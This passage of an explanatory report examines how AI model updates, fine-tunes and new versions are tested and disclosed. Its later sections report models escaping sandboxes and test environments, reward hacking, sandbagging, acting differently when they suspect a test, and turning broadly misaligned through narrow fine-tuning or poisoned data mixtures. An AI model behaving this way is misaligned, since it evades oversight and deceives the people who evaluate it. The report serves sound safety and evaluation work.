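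Rare faults are hard to catch with any small test. Anthropic's routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service. At that rate, a customer who asked 500 independent questions would have had about a 41% chance of never encountering it, and one bad answer among 500 would look like ordinary variation. The requests were also not fully independent, because once a server of the wrong kind had handled a request, follow-up messages were likely to go to it too. As a result, a few people got many bad answers while most noticed nothing.

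The test also has to use the same product that people use. xAI said that the July fault affected only the bot on X, so a customer who tested Grok through xAI's programming interface would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's 2026 changes also left its programming interface for other companies unaffected, but they did affect Claude Code and two related products.

Outsiders have found some changes without a test set. Golbeck noticed that Grok's replies about South Africa made nearly identical points no matter what she or others asked. Chatbots normally vary their wording, so she concluded that someone had written the answer into the instructions.

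When a company publishes its system prompts, outsiders can test how each one affects the model. According to The Decoder, New York Times reporters used Grok's programming interface to run it with system prompts xAI had used at different times, and asked it 41 political questions written by a research center at the University of Chicago. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, but with the July prompt it took a position. This method isolates the effect of a published prompt, but it cannot reproduce Grok's behavior on the night of 7 July unless the tester knows which retired lines the code added to the prompt.

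A chatbot that searches the web can start giving different answers even when its maker changes nothing. After the July episode, people who asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname sometimes got "MechaHitler", because the model has no surname, searched for one and found jokes about that episode. Willison (2025), a programmer's blog, quotes xAI's explanation and links to the public record of the fix, which added a line telling Grok to rely on its own analysis. A change test fits this case poorly, because xAI had no change to screen until it wrote the fix.

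### Update opacity

Users can know that a system has changed and still not understand why its answers are different. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley coined the term "update opacity" for cases where expert users cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. Ferrario and Hatherley trace it to three causes: the developer may have kept no usable record of what changed, the user may not be able to get the record in time, or the record may be too technical to help the user.

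Their main example is software that advises emergency doctors on whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer the patient to a specialist center or keep watching. New scanner software slightly changes the images, so the provider retrains the model on recent cases. Overall accuracy improves a little, but the model recommends a transfer more often for some elderly patients and switches between treatment and transfer more often in borderline cases. The doctors had learned over eight months when to trust the program, and part of what they learned is now wrong.

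Suppose the new version then fails to recommend a transfer for a patient who needed one, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that the software met every legal requirement, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it bought the software, but neither can show that the doctor on duty knew about the change.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose that providers announce only the changes that cross a threshold. The provider chooses a set of measures, such as accuracy and the share of each age group that the software refers for transfer, and records their values when the system goes into use. After each update, it measures them again and calculates how far the whole set has moved from the starting values. If that distance exceeds the threshold, the provider has to tell users.

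The choice of measures can determine whether a provider must disclose an update. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 0.90 to 0.91 and the share of patients over 75 whom the program refers from 0.30 to 0.38. The two differences add up to a distance of 0.09, so with a threshold of 0.05 the provider must disclose the update. If the provider had listed only accuracy, the distance would be 0.01 and it would not have to tell doctors. Under the proposal, the notice appears in the program itself as a short banner identifying which patients may get different recommendations, and auditors can see a full record.

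The proposal improves on the nuclear rule by measuring every update against the starting values, so ten small updates that all push in the same direction will eventually cross the threshold. But if the provider discloses a large change and reverses it a year later, the distance falls back to zero and the proposal requires no notice, even though the doctors have spent that year getting used to the changed version. A provider could avoid this by also measuring the distance from the last version it told users about.

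The threshold would have done little for users of GPT-4o. OpenAI's launch tests did not measure sycophancy, so a distance calculated from them would probably have been small. The company expected a subtle update, and its measurements were consistent with that. The threshold helps a developer decide which known changes to announce, but the developer still has to find the others.

### Pinning a version and reading the notes

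Version pinning means naming an exact, dated version of a model in a business's software instead of using whichever is current. Developers that rent models to businesses commonly offer it. The pharmacy could pin its assistant to one version, test the successor for a month and switch when satisfied. Pinning keeps the pharmacy from being moved to a new version until the developer retires the old one, which it can do whenever it chooses.

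Server faults can still affect customers who pin a model version. The routing fault in August 2025 affected requests for Sonnet 4 even when customers had asked for that model by name. Pinning also delays repairs. A customer who had pinned the flattering version of GPT-4o would have kept it after everyone else had gone back to the old one, so a developer needs a way to withdraw a version that turns out to be harmful.

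People who use a chat application usually have no such choice. In the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user asked for a simple list of changes before each update and a way to postpone or decline it. OpenAI promised something like the list. Letting users postpone or decline updates is harder, because if millions of people could keep old versions, the company would have to run and monitor them all, including the ones it had replaced for safety reasons.

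A notice may also have less effect than intended. When Anthropic lowered the default reasoning level in Claude Code in March 2026, it explained the change in a message inside the product. Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. The company added more reminders that they could change the setting, but most kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

For now, the law does little to make developers tell users about such changes. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep version changes traceable in their technical documentation. That documentation is for regulators and auditors, and the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027. EU and California rules for general-purpose models cover reports to regulators or published safety reports, and do not specifically require a developer to tell a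 chatbot's users when it edits the system prompt.

Even a large customer may not know who can change the product it has bought. Days after the July episode, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI for a version of Grok. Jewish Insider reported that a group of House Democrats asked the defense secretary whether Musk could "unilaterally access, modify, or influence" it, and what would prevent unauthorized changes. A buyer's contract can require notice of every change to the weights, the instructions and the serving software, and give the buyer the right to rerun its own tests before a change takes effect. Emergency fixes would need an exception that allows the notice and tests to follow within a day or two.

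## Fine-tuning: small changes with large effects

A buyer whose contract requires notice of every change to a model's weights still has to decide which changes to test. Screening under 10 CFR 50.59 works for a pump because engineers know what each part does. A fine-tune can adjust millions of numbers, and nobody knows what each one does, so a screener needs some other way to judge the change before training. The obvious candidates are the amount of data, the computing power, the subject, and whether the examples look harmless.

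### A hundred examples

The amount of fine-tuning data is easy to check, but it is a poor guide to the effect. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2024, first posted in 2023). The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to prompts from a set that OpenAI had published to show that its safety training prevented such answers. An online summary of the work, *Fine tuning Aligned Language Models Can Compromise Safety*, reports that ten examples were enough, at a cost of less than $0.20, and that training on harmless datasets also weakened the model's safety.

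In those attacks, the training data resembled the harm, but Betley and colleagues then found a case in which it didn't. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on answers containing code with undisclosed security holes. The resulting model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity, all in reply to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Nature* published the work in January 2026, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

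The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) and got the same effect. The largest rise, 23 percentage points, was on a test of deception.

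This kind of fine-tune uses very little compute. The pharmacy's fine-tune used about a millionth of the European Commission's one-third threshold, and Schreiber and Goldstein trained their open models on 5,400 examples, about half as many as the pharmacy used.

Lowering the size threshold wouldn't help, because fine-tunes of the same size can have opposite results. When Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Domingues and colleagues made a similar comparison in a benchmark, fine-tuning eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause broad misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also fine-tuned each model on the same prompts with good answers, which barely changed its behavior.

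### What the subject and the model reveal

The subject of the training data is a somewhat better guide to the risk of misalignment than its size. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became more misaligned on a general test. With insecure code, this happened in only 28% of the combinations of model and training run. They attribute the difference to the overlap between medical advice and test questions about harm. A screener could therefore reasonably flag data about patient safety before data about code. But it couldn't clear a dataset just because the subject seems harmless, since the effect was first found with insecure code.

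The choice of model matters too. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception and sycophancy, on 3,202 test items, and left out items on the same subject as the training data. They express the change as a share of how much worse the model could have become:

Δ = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

where r₀ and r₁ are the rates of the behavior before and after the fine-tune. If a model deceives in 20% of its answers before and 60% after, Δ is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. Averaged over all datasets and behaviors, Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001.

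These scores have no clear relation to model size. Schreiber and Goldstein, by contrast, found a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity, with consistent effects only in models above 200 billion weights. Domingues and colleagues tested no model above 70 billion, so their scores don't show whether the effect is stronger in the largest models. The extreme scores are also hard to interpret. Ministral lost almost seven points of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. The fine-tuning method reached only part of Qwen3.8-27B's network, which has an unusual design, and this may explain the model's near-zero score. A company that decided this model was safe to fine-tune might see a larger effect with another training method.

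A narrow fine-tune may have wide effects because it strengthens a pattern the model already had. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the effect to a few directions in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. When the researchers blocked these directions throughout training, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added the directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned, the rate rose to as much as 45.4%. The first step of training already pushed the model this way, by an amount that depended on the intent behind the data. A developer could check for this shift very early, but a customer who rents the model has no access to its activations.

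In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found an early signal in activations. They used a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This signal comes from the questions rather than the training data, so it is more useful for choosing test questions than for deciding which datasets to reject.

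Testing the model's answers before the fine-tune is not enough either. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that two models can give identical answers to every question and still react differently to the same later update. The researchers also deliberately trained a model so that one harmless training step made it misaligned, but they don't claim that ordinary training produces such models.

### Forecasting the effect from the data

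Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether the damage from fine-tuning can be predicted before training. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure before and after. For each combination of model, dataset and failure, a forecaster had to estimate the probability that the failure would become significantly more common. The researchers reserved the five strongest models and some of the datasets for the final test.

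Leading AI models did poorly when asked directly to forecast which cases would go wrong. They scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a case that went wrong a higher risk than one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. A purpose-built system scored 0.80. In this system, an AI model samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and rates how consistently and how broadly they push toward bad behavior. A simple formula then combines the ratings with the usual frequency of the failure and the model's behavior before training. Differences between datasets explained more of the outcomes than differences between models or failures, so reading the data is the right place to start.

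The system's forecasts were right 69.7% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad outcomes. In the original test set, about 22% of cases went wrong. If a company screened 1,000 cases with that failure rate, and the system was right 70% of the time on both good and bad ones, it would flag 154 of the 220 bad cases and 234 of the 780 harmless ones. It would clear the other 612, of which 66, or about one in nine, would be bad. That share would be lower for everyday fine-tunes, because Chen and colleagues designed many of their datasets to cause failures. Still, companies should use forecasts this weak only to decide which fine-tunes to test first, not which ones can skip testing.

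Filtering for harmful content does not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues found that training on 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, still increased misalignment on the multiple-choice test, even though the conversations had passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. Removing the examples that the forecasting system flagged made the increase smaller in all four models tested, but the benefit was unclear in open-ended conversations. Anthropic also reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

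### Harmless alone, harmful in a mixture

Even a test of the fine-tuned model can mislead a company that later combines the training data with other data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users to the training data, the fresh copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

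The same pattern appeared with other kinds of data. Each "poisoned" example, meaning one linked to the unwanted behavior, contains a cue, such as the name Michael, that the clean examples lack.

| Behavior when the cue is present | Poisoned examples only | Mixed with clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| writes like someone from the 19th century, after training on outdated bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
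| gives misaligned answers, after training on examples of cheating on tests | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| mistakes other digits for a 7 (an image classifier) | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The explanation is that the poisoned lists always contain both the number task and the name, so training cannot separate their effects. It links German mostly to the number task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without any link to German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple model of how much of the behavior the fine-tuned model picks up:

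L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + qm))

In this formula, n is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c stand for how strongly training resists linking the behavior to the task and to the cue, respectively. With n = 5,000, a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3% without clean examples. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to about 76%, while adding unrelated data (q = 0) leaves it at about 3%. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the close match with the experiment is not strong evidence for the model.

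The effect has limits. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples to show it, and it vanished when the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions. They built the poisoned data themselves and tested only small models. Still, two datasets could each pass a company's test but cause harm when combined. The nuclear industry's guide lets a licensee evaluate interdependent changes together, which assumes that someone knows they are interdependent. Testing the exact mixture of fine-tuning data the company will use is safer.

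### Why most fine-tunes do less damage

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only two became misaligned in both runs, and three more did in one. The misalignment usually appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, had learned 93% of the coding task after eight of 40 training steps, before any significant misalignment appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't let customers stop at a chosen step, so for GPT-4o the researchers made each training step much smaller. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task.

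Schreiber and Goldstein's conclusion that emergent misalignment is "an avoidable training artifact" is too optimistic for the medical data, where no run could avoid misalignment and keep 90% of the task. The method also depends on testing the model at intervals to find the last safe step, so it protects only against the harms that the tests measure. A single score can miss some of these harms. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tunes with identical scores on the eight original questions. In 68% of the pairs, the scores for at least one type of behavior differed by more than 0.20. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on average on the eight questions, but the training increased discrimination.

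Repairs can also be incomplete. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers tried to correct misaligned models by mixing harmless data into the training data or training the models further on harmless data. The models behaved well on ordinary prompts, but the misalignment returned when a prompt resembled the harmful training data. A company that repairs a fine-tuned model should therefore include such prompts in its tests, although that requires knowing what the harmful data looked like.

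### Calculating a safe region in advance

A company could also limit how far fine-tuning can move the model's weights, instead of trying to predict its effect. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a range for each weight. As long as every weight stays within its range, the model is guaranteed to keep a stated property, whatever data the update uses.

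The first step is to choose a measurable property, such as at least 90% accuracy on a task. The second is to calculate how much the model's outputs could change if its weights changed. Suppose a filter gives each message a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and blocks the message if the score is above zero. With weights of 1 and −1, a harmful message with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 scores 1, so the filter blocks it. If each weight may change by up to 0.3, the score can change by at most 0.3 × (2 + 1) = 0.9, so the score stays above zero. If each weight may change by up to 0.4, the score could fall to −0.2 and the message could get through.

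In a network with several layers, the method passes the lowest and highest possible values from each layer to the next. A program then widens the range allowed for each weight as far as it can while the worst-case accuracy still meets the requirement. The ranges can differ, so weights that matter little for the old task have more room to change.

In the last step, when somebody proposes an update, the program resets any weight that has left its range to the nearest permitted value. In the example, if training moves the first weight from 1 to 1.5, the program sets it to 1.3. This can make the update less effective, but the guarantee still holds.

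The calculation uses a sample of test cases, so the requirement needs a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is about 3.9 percentage points, so the worst-case accuracy on the sample must be at least 93.9% to guarantee 90% accuracy on similar cases.

The method could prevent drift better than 50.59 does. Every update has to stay within the original ranges, so small changes cannot add up to a breach of the property. Checking an update also doesn't require judging whether the change is minimal.

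So far, however, the researchers have guaranteed only accuracy, and only for small networks or small parts of large ones:

- a digit-reading network whose two convolutional layers, which scan the image, have about 1,800 weights between them, followed by one ordinary layer
- the classifier at the end of ResNet18, an image network of about 11 million weights
- a single layer, with a few thousand weights, that detects hate speech or classifies sentiment from the output of a large language model

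The language tests kept the large models fixed and trained only a single layer, first to detect hate speech in one dataset and then further on five others. The method guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the first dataset, although the updated layer was sometimes slightly worse on the new data than one trained with a standard method.

The method is hard to scale because it assumes the worst case at every layer, even when those cases could not occur together. The calculated output ranges therefore become too wide in deep networks, and the method can end up allowing almost no change to the early layers. The property must also be one that a program can score. Nobody has a formula for "does not flatter users", and accuracy on a fixed set of messages does not measure how well a filter handles new ways to get around it. A developer could use the method now for a small safety filter that runs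 on top of a fixed model, but not for retraining the model behind a chatbot.

### One tested model is one draw

Without such a guarantee, a company has to train the model and test it. But a test of one fine-tuned model is weak evidence about the next one, even if the recipe is the same. Llama-3.1-70B became significantly misaligned in only one of Schreiber and Goldstein's two runs. If a recipe goes wrong in one run out of five, a single run has an 80% chance of looking fine, and five runs have a 33% chance of all looking fine. Domingues and colleagues ran each of their fine-tunes only once, so their low scores don't establish that a model would resist the same data every time.

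Average results can hide this problem. The recipe that Choi and colleagues found to fail in about one run in five had an average score of 0.884, above the required 0.70. Of the 27 recipes whose average met the requirement, 15 failed in more than one run in ten. These failures were losses of ability, not signs of misalignment, but an average can hide failures in any property that varies between runs.

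A company needs 59 successful runs to support a limit of one failure in twenty, but 22 if it accepts a limit of one in ten and 90% confidence. Any failure raises the number of runs needed. With three failures in 59 runs, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 11%, so neither limit is established.

New data can also invalidate the claim. Choi and colleagues' training procedure never failed in 59 runs on question-answering data, but it failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogue. A fine-tuning service that tests its procedure on its own data therefore cannot promise the same failure rate to a customer who supplies different data.

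The extra runs are practical for small models. Training and testing a model 59 times took less than seven minutes for the smallest one and about 2.6 hours for one with 14 billion weights. A company that cannot do this for a much larger model can still test the exact file of weights it plans to release. The approval should then cover only that file, and any retraining would need a new test, even with the same data and settings.

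## New model versions: how developers decide what to test again

A developer that tests the exact file it plans to release still has to decide how much testing to do. A full safety assessment of a leading model covers whether it deceives people, whether it could help someone with biological weapons, and much else, and new versions arrive quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 six weeks after Opus 4.7, according to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review by the blogger thezvi. The new model's system card, the developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests, ran to 244 pages.

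Developers therefore need a rule for deciding which versions get a full assessment and which get a shorter check. The EU's Code of Practice sets one for companies that sign it, but several developers had already written their own.

### From a number to a judgment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, used to set numerical thresholds for retesting. The October 2024 version required a comprehensive assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last model assessed that way. A model qualified if automated tests in risky subjects showed a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the training method, so doubling both gives four times as much.

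This rule handled small steps better than 10 CFR 50.59 does, because it compared each model with the last one Anthropic had fully assessed rather than the last one released. Suppose each new version has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The third version after the assessed model has about 3.4 times that model's effective compute, and the fourth has about 5.1 times, so the fourth needs a full assessment even though it is a small step from the third.

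The original 2023 policy required an assessment after three months of improvements instead of six. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that it once finished an assessment three days late. Extending a deadline after missing it looks bad, but the company's reason was plausible, because the short interval pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing well. Some of the tests did not let the model reason step by step before answering, which can make a model look weaker than it is.

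Other developers chose different triggers. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models again at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version called for a safety case review before launch once a model reaches certain capability levels. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed the timing and frequency of tests among the elements they share, though each company has its own approach.

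Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped the number. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose main risks it has already analyzed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of concluding that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks than those models, either by acting against its developers' intentions in high-stakes settings or by automating research.

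The policy doesn't define "significantly". Anthropic replaced a figure with this word, whereas the nuclear industry replaced vague wording with figures such as the 10% allowance. Anthropic explains that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has become dangerous. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. That criticism is fair for the trigger, since an outsider can't check a judgment that has no stated threshold. The fixed schedule for Risk Reports is easier to check, and it limits how long a mistaken judgment can stand.

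One passage in the new policy comes close to a nuclear licensee's duty to keep its plant and its safety analysis report in agreement. Anthropic must keep using safeguards as its Risk Reports describe them or report noteworthy deviations, usually in the next Risk Report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk.

OpenAI's safeguard requirements depend on the level of ability a model reaches, not on how much it has changed since the last version. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, it needs them during development too. A new version could therefore improve a great deal within the High level without reaching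 a new threshold.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote in 2026 to meet its EU and California duties, fills part of this gap. According to BlockPort's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reassesses risks under the framework at least every six months, and sooner if further training changes what a model can do or new integrations raise the risk.

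In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, which includes the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. It strengthened its safeguards as if the model had reached that level. Screening under the nuclear rule also handles doubt by assuming the more serious case.

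### Claude Opus 4.1, below the threshold

Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in August 2025, three months after Opus 4. The company concluded in its *System Card Addendum* (2025) that the new model met neither of the 2024 criteria. Under the policy, "no further testing is necessary" in that case.

Anthropic ran a shorter set of tests anyway. The share of harmful responses to requests that clearly broke its usage rules fell from 2.73% to 1.24%, which exceeded the margins of error. Both models refused fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. Anthropic also had an AI model act out 290 extreme scenarios with each version, such as a user seeking nuclear weapons, and Opus 4.1 cooperated with serious misuse about 25% less often.

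Other results were slightly worse. Opus 4.1 had the same average rate of reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a task by a trick, such as writing code that prints the expected answer without computing it. But it did worse on some individual tests, and Anthropic thought it might be somewhat more likely to cheat in real use. It also seemed to suspect slightly more often that it was being tested.

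Anthropic's decision looks reasonable, since none of these shifts was large. But its rule was about capability, while the decline was in how the model tends to behave. A model can become more inclined to cheat without any gain in effective compute, just as a small fine-tune can remove a model's refusals. Anthropic's separate reason for skipping the thorough behavior assessment was that it had built Opus 4.1 in a way that should have kept its behavior similar. Edison made a comparable prediction about its steam generators at San Onofre. Anthropic at least checked its prediction, though its test of whether the models would resort to blackmail used versions "extremely similar, but not identical" to the released ones.

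By 2026, the baseline for comparison had changed to Anthropic's most capable model, which was Claude Mythos Preview when Opus 4.8 was assessed. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond that model. With safeguards off, however, Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than its predecessor on most cybersecurity tests. Anthropic also found Sonnet 5.5 no more capable than its most advanced models.

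Comparing a new model with the company's strongest one shows whether the company is facing a danger it hasn't analyzed, but not whether people who use the older version are about to get a more dangerous tool. If the strongest model were open only to selected partners, a weaker model that anyone could use might add more risk to the world, and this comparison would not reveal it.

### Small version numbers, large differences

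In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results for three OpenAI models on its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy. The network had modern protections, and AISI had not planted a way in. A model started on a connected machine without login details and had to recover the scrambled password of the administrator who controlled the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* report the results.

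| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | none | all 11 completed runs | all 12 runs |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI defenders were responding, and a setup error gave the Astra models a better starting position than AISI intended. So the results don't show that either model could break into a well-defended company. These limits matter less when comparing versions, provided Sol had the same starting position.

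GPT-6.2 cut the cost of an attack by about 60% compared with GPT-6, although its version number suggests a minor update. The size of the previous step, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, depends on the test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared those two models on attacks against real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved a challenge in the top category. On Zero Energy, by contrast, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%.

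Long tasks can produce this kind of jump. Suppose an attack needs 20 steps in a row. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack about 1% of the time (0.8^20). At 97% per step it completes the attack 54% of the time, and at 99.5% it does so 90% of the time. Real models can retry failed steps, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a modest gain on individual steps can turn a model that rarely finishes an attack into one that usually does. Whether a new version meets a trigger such as "four times" or "significantly more" therefore depends heavily on which test the developer uses.

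A test can also become too easy. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The Astra models solve it every time, so only speed and cost on this network can still show whether the next version is more dangerous.

A model's capabilities can change even when its name doesn't. AISI tested two checkpoints, or saved stages of training, of Claude Mythos Preview on an earlier network that takes 32 steps to break. The first succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That difference alone is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally capable checkpoints would produce a gap at least this large in the newer one's favor nearly one time in five. But the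 newer checkpoint also broke into a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten.

A developer also needs to run these tests on new versions it didn't train to hack. AISI sees hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of general improvement in areas like programming and working independently, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

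### Tests that the model recognizes

Hazard can also appear to fall sharply between versions. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's November report on the launch of Mythos 5.2.

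This may be a real improvement, but a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 96% of the sandbox scenarios, never broke out when it did, and broke out 78% of the time when it didn't. The overall rate would be 0.04 × 0.78, or 3.1%, which is what Anthropic measured. In real work that looked nothing like a test, the rate would be 78%. The 3.1% figure can't rule out this behavior, though there is no evidence for it. AISI's figure comes from different tests, and a model may consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is.

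Anthropic's own measure points to a smaller effect. The company uses interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal computations, to find conversations in which the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. If these shares applied in the sandbox, with 5.1's share standing in for Mythos 5, and such awareness always prevented a breakout, the breakout rate in scenarios without it would have fallen from 60% (39/65) to 5.4% (3.1/57). That is still an elevenfold drop, so most of the improvement would be real under these assumptions.

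The second calculation is probably closer to the truth, because it counts only cases in which awareness affected what the model did. It still depends on the tools finding most such cases, and Anthropic concedes that its measurements of awareness are imperfect. The main gap, as cheema argues, is that Anthropic's system card offers little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behavior. Anthropic could narrow this gap by running each scenario twice on both versions, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible. If the versions differed by about the same amount in both runs, the comparison would be much more convincing.

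A model's awareness of being tested can also distort tests of ability, usually in a more dangerous direction. In its Risk Report, Anthropic warns that a model might "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, because a person told it to or by its own choice, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model that sandbagged a test of weapons knowledge would look no more capable than its predecessor, so Anthropic would see no reason to publish a new analysis. The nuclear rule doesn't face this problem, because a pump performs the same whether or not an engineer is testing it.

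Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, for example by building scenarios from records of real work inside the company. The real work is also a source of evidence.

### Research, staff use, release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated environments, and its most advanced models have no live internet access during training. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work, and in external deployment, customers get it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. Each review covers the safeguards as well as the model, since a model that is safe in isolation may not be safe with access to the company's code.

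OpenAI gave employees limited access to a model it had trained to work on its own for long periods. Their use revealed new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). The company paused access and built new tests from what it had learned.

But staff use also exposes the company to the model, because employees can let it reach the wider internet, internal messages, source code and other company systems, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains. Staff use is more like connecting the nuclear plant's diesel-driven pump to the running plant, with extra people watching it, than like testing the pump in its separate building.

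Isolation can also fail. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On 20 September, a model in training used a network configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes a section on its review process before internal deployment. In November, the company's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. That would give staff time to test the model before it could help build its successor.

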